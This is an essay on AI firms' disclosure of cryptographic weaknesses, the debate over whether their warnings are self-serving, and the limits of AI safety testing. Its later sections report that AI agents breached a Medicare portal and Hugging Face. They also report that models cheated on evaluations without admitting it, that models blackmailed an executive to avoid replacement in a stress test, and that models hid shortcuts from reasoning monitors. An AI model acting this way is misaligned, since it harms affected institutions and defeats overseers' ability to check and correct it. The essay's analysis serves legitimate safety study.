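Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps digital information secret and proves who sent it. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each firm had found weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The firms said the public faced no immediate threat from them.

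The firms had gone to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The remedy was to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers and based on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The same day, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the move. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance for organisations in general.

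Anthropic and OpenAI responded by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and starting to add safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They also brought forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. But this engineering doesn't protect a bank from someone else who makes the same discovery, and the firms pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Safety work inside an AI firm cannot replace a public warning, because the bank has to replace its own encryption and has little reason to hurry until someone tells it that the old methods are weaker than everyone thought.

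The firms also showed that it is possible to warn people without giving attackers the means to do harm. They withheld their methods and even the dates of their discoveries. People can replace a vulnerable system without knowing how to attack it.

They do need to know which cryptographic system is affected, however, and neither the firms nor the government named it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) calls the process "messy and confusing". The NSA had written separately of a "significant threat", while its joint statement with the other agencies ruled out an immediate and widespread one. Anthropic had also published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards on 30 November, and many people mixed up the two findings. Without details, people speculated, and some feared that banks and large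 parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how security professionals had little information to work from. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that runs much of the internet's infrastructure, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of web encryption were affected. A former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the notices. A respected programmer tried to infer the hidden discovery from the list of methods that the NSA wanted removed. Soghoian worries that panic leads to a rushed change of systems, which costs more than a planned one and can knock out important services. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) were more measured. They said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption,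 but that businesses should move quickly anyway.

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose owners authorise payments with cryptographic signatures. On 3 December its price fell by more than 10 percent to under $51,000 (Tangermann, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, 2026). By early 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The firms' reassurance later that day did little to lift the price, which rose about 3 percent but lost that gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

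The figures don't support blaming the warning for the whole loss. Bitcoin's implied price was about $82,000 on 4 November and about $57,000 just before the fall on 3 December. It had therefore lost roughly $25,000 before that day, and it lost roughly $16,000 more over the next two days.

It is also unclear whether the later fall was a harm. If the hidden weakness affects Bitcoin's signatures, investors learned an important truth, and the warning gave Bitcoin's maintainers a strong reason to upgrade it. If it doesn't, investors lost money because the warning was vague. Bitcoin's owners don't know which is the case, though the firms do.

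Telling the government first also has a drawback, because officials then help decide what everyone else hears. Soghoian notes that the NSA also breaks codes, and asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret. He has no evidence that it did, but an agency that benefits from a flaw has a conflict of interest in deciding when to publish it.

In an earlier case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that even the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

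OpenAI could improve its containment and monitoring after the breach, but only Australian officials could repair the portal and decide what to tell patients. They could not respond to an intrusion they did not know about. In December, by contrast, the firms told the government promptly, so most of the people who needed to act could begin, although the public got too little detail.

Better engineering would make disclosures like these faster, because a firm has to notice a breach before it can report it. In July, OpenAI's monitoring took days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

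### Design, guard, warn

Engineers and lawyers settled a smaller version of this dispute long ago. Manufacturers of dangerous machines have always been tempted to print a warning and leave the danger in place, and the rule that grew up in response puts the possible remedies in order. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it for machinery in *Safety of machinery* (2010), the standard known as ISO 12100. A company designing a meat slicer, for example, would follow three steps:

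1. It removes hazards through the design itself, for instance by eliminating sharp edges that the machine does not need.
2. It guards against the hazards that remain. The slicer needs a blade, so the company fits a cover, and a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts the cover.
3. It tells users about the residual risk, which is whatever danger is left after the first two steps. Someone who takes the blade out to clean it can still get cut.

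Under the standard, the company may not use the third step, information for users, as a substitute for safe design or guards where these are feasible.

American product law similarly puts safer design before warnings. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised this law in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 2, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings. The institute explains in a comment that design comes first because warnings may not reach users, who may also be inattentive or have little motive to follow them. When a safer design is reasonable, the manufacturer must adopt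 it rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk in place.

Applied to AI, the rule partly supports each side. A firm that could contain its agents at reasonable cost, but instead published an essay about how dangerous they were, would break the rule, and Huang's impatience with it would be justified. But a firm that had done all the verification he asked for would still have to tell people about the risks that remained. Engineering reduces the number of risks that require a warning, but it would remove the need for warnings only if it removed every significant risk.

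But the rule was made for people who buy and use products, and it helps less as warnings become more general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were research models that OpenAI had no plans to sell, so a rule about products on sale does not strictly cover them. Section 10 of the same Restatement, which covers warnings after a sale, offers a useful analogy. It sets four conditions for a duty to warn, and the cases in this dispute meet them to very different degrees.

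| Condition | Cryptographic weaknesses | Medicare breach | Hinton's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Yes | Yes, once it has detected the breach | Unclear, since the estimate is a guess |
| It can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk | Yes, though there are very many | Yes, the Australian government | Only partly, since many have heard |
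| Those people can act on a warning | Yes, by changing their encryption | Yes, by securing the portal | Hardly at all as individuals |
| The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble | Probably | Yes, since telling one government is cheap | Yes, if the guess is anywhere near right |

Amodei's forecast about the internet falls in between. He specified a mechanism, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and a period of six to twelve months, so the people who run large networks could prepare. The more a forecast resembles this one, the more of the case for a product warning applies to it.

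One part of the law favours Huang. Under section 2, manufacturers generally need not warn about dangers that are obvious or widely known because, according to the institute's comments, such warnings may make people pay less attention to other warnings. This reasoning is close to his claim that the public has already got the message. Both count against repeated forecasts but not against new disclosures.

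The analogy with product labels fails when it comes to choice. Someone who reads the label on a meat slicer can buy a different slicer or none, but nobody can opt out of the effects of frontier models. A forecast about the whole technology therefore leaves most people only political choices, such as how to vote or what to ask of their government. Hinton and Coxon also aren't selling anything, so they have no seller's duty to warn. The case for forecasts like theirs has to rest on the public's claim to know about the risks and on the need for firms and governments to act together.

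## The view that AI firms' warnings serve the firms

Some critics would rather not rely on the firms' engineers, as Huang asked the public to do, or listen to the firms' warnings, as Amodei asked. They point out that the engineering and the warnings come from the same few companies, which have enormous sums at stake. They want public authorities to deal with the harm AI is already doing.

The technology writer Karl Bode comes closest to holding this view in full. He thinks the American regulators who should protect the public no longer function, and that coverage of Coxon's resignation drew attention away from this deadlier problem. Companies meanwhile use automation to make health care harder to get and to undermine organised labour. Bode accepts that someone might use agents to design a bioweapon or take down a power grid, and he thinks the alarm about automated hacking is mostly genuine.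 But he finds the idea that software will become aware and kill everyone absurd. Coxon's warning doesn't require software to be aware, though. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes his fear of "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and nobody supposed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were conscious.

Philip Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, criticizes the way the industry has taught people to think about AI. He argues that its leaders present themselves as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that journalists then assume they must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball would rather challenge the industry's framing than argue about the number.

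Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, worries more about the proposed controls on AI than about the dangers they are meant to prevent. He thinks an almost religious belief in superintelligence drives both the firms and their gloomiest critics. In his view, the controls they favour would leave AI to "an unaccountable monopoly", and everyone else would know less about the technology and have fewer tools to defend themselves.

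Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, wants governments to rely mainly on existing laws, amended where necessary and applied sector by sector, because AI in medicine raises different problems from AI in national security. His position resembles Huang's, but Lind also distrusts self-regulation. He notes that most of the successes one of its defenders lists come from industries that can't do the public much harm. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, in support of using existing law, but the post he quotes also calls for officials to pursue new efforts alongside the old laws.

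### Advertising, distraction and capture

Critics accuse the firms of three ulterior motives, which the blogger Scott Alexander describes before rejecting them all.

The simplest way the warnings could serve the firms is as advertising, since a model capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of commercial work. Huang alleged something similar when he said that the fears helped to bring in cybersecurity business. A claim that a model can find security flaws no human expert has noticed might well help to sell it. But the employees' letter and Amodei's essay contain the warning that a model's makers may lose control of it, which ought to put customers off. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he added that many executives soften their language for the press and sound more afraid in private.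 If he is right, those executives understate their fears in public, whereas advertising would give them a reason to exaggerate.

Distraction is the motive closest to Bode's complaint, although he blames the press at least as much as the firms. A newspaper that fills its front page with stories about extinction has less room for stories about plagiarism or data centres' water use. The accusation assumes that people who worry more about one danger will worry less about another, but researchers tested this in an experiment and found no such effect.

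Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular of the three accusations. Regulatory capture happens when an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition instead of protecting the public. Suppose a new law makes every AI developer pay $10 million a year for safety audits. A firm with billions in revenue could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to close, so the big firm could gain from a law that costs it money. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

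Whether a proposal serves the firms depends heavily on its details. Amodei wants limits on the pace of frontier development, which would fall first on the firms at the frontier, including his own, and would spare a start-up with a small model. But a limit that holds every firm to the same pace also keeps the leaders ahead. He also wants competition law to allow an agreement on pace, which a cartel would welcome because each member could spend less on keeping up with the others. Huang presumably had this in mind when he told CBS, as Hong reports, that the firms were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

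One would expect such a request from both frightened and greedy executives. A government that granted it would need to check that the firms were spending the time on safety.

### Did the warnings come before the companies?

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the firms are just as worried, that the firms' leaders gave the same warnings before they had firms, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

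His evidence about the leaders is good, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the firm could raise more money.

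Amodei's 2026 plan has a precursor from nine years earlier, so he is very unlikely to have invented his fears to sell Anthropic's products. But a company can still choose when to publicize a belief it has long held. The founders' early views are also less independent than they seem, because people who expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful were probably more likely than others to start AI companies.

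Some former employees risked or gave up money to speak freely, which people don't usually do to advertise a company. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too.

All this is evidence of sincerity, which several of the critics already grant. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the insiders mean what they say but sees no reason to believe them. He says that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement that developed around blogs about reasoning and the future of AI. If so, the warnings of a hundred worried experts may count as only one independent opinion. Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, and Petti thinks its leaders are true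 believers. Alexander can answer these three critics only with evidence from people outside both the companies and the movement.

### What AI researchers said when asked

Alexander bases this on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Alexander adds that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72 percent wanted safety research given higher priority.

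Surveys like this can overstate concern if worried people are more likely to answer. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how her team tried to prevent this in the 2023 edition, which used a very similar method. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 percent replied. The precaution was sensible. When other researchers put an adapted version of the extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection.

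The wording makes a difference too. Each respondent received one of three questions at random:

- One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment.
- Another asked for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI.
- The last asked about future AI advances again, but only within the next 100 years.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues report that the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more in 2023 ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question. Alexander doesn't say which question produced his "over half" for 2024. All three questions combined human extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so many of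 the worried were hopeful on balance.

The 2023 results partly answer Karpf. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given it little or no thought produced the same median of 5 percent, so one subculture can't account for the figure. But the respondents least likely to have absorbed the movement's opinions have also thought least about the question, so their agreement is weak evidence that 5 percent is right.

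"Just as concerned" is a little too strong. In 2023 the median was at least 5 percent in both industry and universities, which supports Alexander. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, found academics more sceptical than staff at frontier firms about explosive growth from AI that speeds up AI research, the prospect behind much of Amodei's present alarm. Still, 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

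Grace treats the answers as rough guesses. She thinks they are useful mainly because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey disproves that. The survey also disproves the idea that only the companies are worried.

### What the warnings cost the firms

Alexander's remaining argument, that the plots would be foolish, gained some support a month after he made it. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the firms from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). In their complaint, they allege that the firms are on an "unlawful path to disaster" and cite the firms' leaders' own statements about the danger as evidence.

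Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among the allegedly unlawful practices. No court had ruled on the suit when Bot Mutiny wrote, and it may well fail. But if it succeeded, it would stop five of the largest developers and leave their smaller rivals free to continue, the opposite of regulatory capture. The warnings may also hurt the firms in other cases, because a company that has publicly said its product might be catastrophic will find it hard to convince a jury that it was unaware of the danger. The firms also face a separate antitrust suit over an agreement to slow down.

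However, a reputation for caution is valuable to a company. Amodei himself says that Anthropic's practices help it recruit. Executives also misjudge things, so a plan that ended in court may have looked clever beforehand. The harm to the companies makes a cynical plot less likely, but it would be better evidence if their leaders had clearly expected it and spoken anyway.

### Huang's interests

The same suspicion of self-interest applies to the people who dismiss the warnings. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives have been promoting the story that AI safety is a ploy.

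Huang ran Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry uses to train and run its models. Demand for AI had made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, as Hong notes. Slower development of frontier models might have reduced its orders. Huang's alternative would probably have benefited Nvidia too, because AI firms would need many more chips if they used ten times as much computing power for evaluation, and Nvidia would be well placed to sell them. This is an inference from Nvidia's market position, since Huang did not present his advice as a sales plan. Nvidia also sells the platform that it says could have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

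But Huang also said that laboratories should shut down if they could not contain their experiments, and Nvidia would lose some of its best customers if that happened. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain what either Huang or Amodei said.

On CBS, Huang said the talk of doom "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then admitted he did not know what the reasons were. He inferred the bad motive from his belief that the warnings were false, so he could not also use the motive to show that they were false.

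### How far to discount an interested speaker

A warning can be weaker evidence of danger when the speaker profits from alarm, because the speaker may give it even if the danger is not real. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a firm that profits from alarm would warn about it with a probability of 90 percent if it were real and 80 percent if it were not. The firm's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11 percent. Now suppose a speaker with nothing to gain would warn with a probability of 90 percent if the danger were real but only 30 percent if it were not. That speaker's warning should raise the estimate to 25 percent.

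It does not fall below 10 in either case. The firm's motive makes its warning nearly useless as evidence, but the warning is still no reason to think the risk is lower. Samrat X and Sharma make the same point without numbers when they say that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still be deadly.

The discount for self-interest is largest for forecasts, because listeners often have little to go on except the forecaster's judgement. It is much smaller for disclosures that other people can check. OpenAI had plenty of reasons to shape its account of the July breach, but Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. When a firm calls for a policy, its self-interest is a good reason to read the terms closely and see who would gain from them.

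A firm that wants to sell a model has an obvious interest in announcing that the model passed its safety tests. Anyone who dismisses AI firms' warnings as self-serving therefore has at least as much reason to doubt what a firm reports about safety engineering done in private, unless someone outside the firm can repeat the tests.

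## What testing an AI model can and cannot show

If outsiders can repeat a firm's tests, the firm will find it hard to misreport the results. But even honestly reported results may be poor evidence of how a model will behave once millions of people use it. Huang's argument depends on that evidence being good, because he wants firms to rely on evaluation when they decide whether a product is fit to ship.

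### From a threat to a safety case

Nobody can test whether a model is safe in general, so a developer preparing a release starts with a particular threat, such as the model breaking into company networks by itself. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it would add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI calls its top threshold for cyberattacks "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to defenders in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if, given a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. The firm has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how new a strategy has to be.

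Next, the developer tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step testers call elicitation. Poor tools, too little time or a single attempt can produce a reassuringly low score, so a careful tester turns off the safeguards that make the model refuse and gives it roughly what a capable attacker would have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests many models before release, did this in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, and deliberately let the agents use the internet. It later had to publish an incident report about agents doing things nobody had authorized.

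A badly chosen score can hide much of what a model can do. In one AISI test, The Last Ones, an agent has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A tester who counted only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero and missed that models could already get halfway.

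Finally, someone has to use the test scores to argue for a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer might make, including that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop the harm, and that the model would not do it even if it could. Each argument needs different evidence. A low score on a hacking test is evidence that the model is unable to hack, but it is almost no evidence of what the model would do if it were able.

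In 2026, after early tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. The firm could no longer argue that the model was unable to do serious harm, so it had to rely on the safeguards and security controls around the model, which it tested further.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

A successful test shows that a model can do a task, but a failed one shows only that the model did not do it that time, with those tools, instructions and budget. Even ten failures in a row are not conclusive, because a model that succeeds on 26 percent of its attempts will still fail ten times running about once in twenty, and an attacker using that model would need only about four tries on average to succeed.

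A model's failure on a test can quickly go out of date, as results from AISI's cyber ranges show. These ranges are simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses, in which an agent starts with some access and tries to reach a goal. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. On another range, The Last Ones, its scores were still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

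| Test reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
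| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version may have been better, in which case the April test was accurate for the older one. But if a firm uses such a failure in a safety case and then updates the model a month later, the safety case may no longer hold.

Zero Energy was a much harder test. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for models to find, and its builders followed many of the practices recommended to real companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours. AISI had expected the range to hold for much longer. Britain's AI minister said nobody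 had expected a model to solve it until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, the testers could not have told whether the model was too weak or the network was secure, because they had not planted a way in. They learned of a way in only because two later models found one.

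The result may also overstate the models' chances in a real attack. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real security team might notice an intruder who needs fifteen hours. AISI still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that it had not seen in its ranges before. That is a fair description of the models' skill at finding a way in, but it is less clear how often they would succeed against a company that was monitoring its network.

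A model may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, and so appear to have an ability that it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Every model that AISI tested for this behaviour tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked, according to CyberScoop. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded, which they can do by examining and repeating the steps recorded in the run. The record of a failed run, however, does not show what the model might have done with another attempt.

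People are also poor at guessing where a model's abilities stop. The security firm Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, with challenges sorted into four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges and 17 percent of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 and 39 percent. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, but it would be rash to treat that as a ceiling, because GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

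### The arithmetic of clean tests

Besides testing what a model can do, a developer wants to know how often it will do something harmful in ordinary use. The usual method is to run many tests and count the failures, and the best possible result is no failures.

If a model fails on each use with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large n, that rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, the tests would turn up at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound.

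A firm that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be fairly confident that the model's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, it could still fail up to 300,000 times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
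| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number may be zero, but a clean record cannot distinguish zero from 300,000. Whether this matters depends on the type of failure. Most people would tolerate 300,000 rude answers but not 300,000 stolen passwords. Huang expected a tenfold increase in computing power for evaluation. If all of it went to more tests of this kind, another clean record would lower the upper figure from 300,000 to 30,000. That would be a real improvement, but it would still be far from showing that failures are rare enough to ignore.

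Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would expect to wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

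AI firms can run far more copies of their software than aircraft makers can, and a million copies would cut the testing time to about fourteen months. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. A chatbot answering short questions is closer to that exception than a flight computer is.

The tester also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle with agents, because a person may need hours to read the record of one long run. If a firm uses another model to grade the outputs, the grader's mistakes weaken the result. A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, and if it always misses a certain kind of failure, the tests set no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

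Long runs are also expensive. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's solves was $168. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, which a large firm can easily afford, but three billion would cost about $500 billion.

The same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be in a program that has not yet failed. They calculate that if the observer knows only that the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance of its running for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer can be more confident only by starting with strong beliefs about the program, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

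Finding and fixing faults gives less and less reassurance as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Engineers fix those early and are left with the rare ones. For one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

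Huang advises finding the root cause of each failure and improving the process. This is good advice, and it works best on faults that are common enough to find. But a repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini think that engineers need a long run without failures after the last repair before they can trust it. When an AI firm retrains its model to correct one behaviour, it may change others, and the tests the model passed earlier were done on a different version.

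A firm might instead point to its record with previous releases. Littlewood and Strigini say that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the next would still have about a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. They consider even this estimate generous because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, but people are interested in a new frontier model mainly because it can do things the old ones could not.

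### When the model can tell it is being tested

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in use, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. With AI, there are two special reasons to doubt that they are.

Even if only one in a billion possible prompts gets past a model's safeguards, such prompts can turn up far more often in use, because some users search for them. When one attacker finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it.

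The other is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A flight computer can't detect whether it is in the air or in a laboratory, but a language model may recognize a test because its training text includes a lot about how people test language models, and because test scenarios are often a little too neat. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

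That shows that models can recognise a test when asked to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reported in September 2025 that the model had said unprompted that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from one set of automated tests. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. This count is a minimum, because it leaves out cases where the model noticed the test but didn't mention it. Both figures describe models that are now several generations old.

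Evaluation awareness is a problem if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 1,000 are then evidence about ordinary use, and the developer doesn't know which. The number of daily failures the tests can't rule out rises from 300,000 to 3 million.

A model could also behave worse in a test than in real use, for instance by treating an implausible scenario as a game. Researchers disagree about how much such scenarios show. In a 2025 study, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they faced replacement, and some tried to blackmail an executive. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch, one of the researchers, explaining how they closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, though the model could always have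 accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, replied to critics that the researchers had always been clear that this was a stress test and did not represent normal usage.

Hubinger's reply is reasonable, and it implies that a stress test can show that a model is capable of blackmail in some circumstances, but not how often blackmail will happen, because nobody knows how often those circumstances arise. The same caution applies to a result that AISI published in September 2026. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the real target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI has good reason to look for the cause, even though nobody can infer the real-world rate from the rate in simulations.

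Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this reasoning for signs that a model has noticed a test or is about to cheat. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google describes how easily training can spoil this evidence. In one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

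Anyone who measured progress by reading the model's reasoning would have reported a great success, because the model had partly learned to stop writing about its shortcuts, which is easier than giving them up. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar result from OpenAI. When they deliberately penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it kept cheating but hid its intention. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. This policy is sensible, and it means that developers can keep using one of their best sources of evidence only if they do not penalise what it shows. Even without such an accident, reading the reasoning may miss cheating, because AISI found that the models in its study of cheating often did not reason about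 it.

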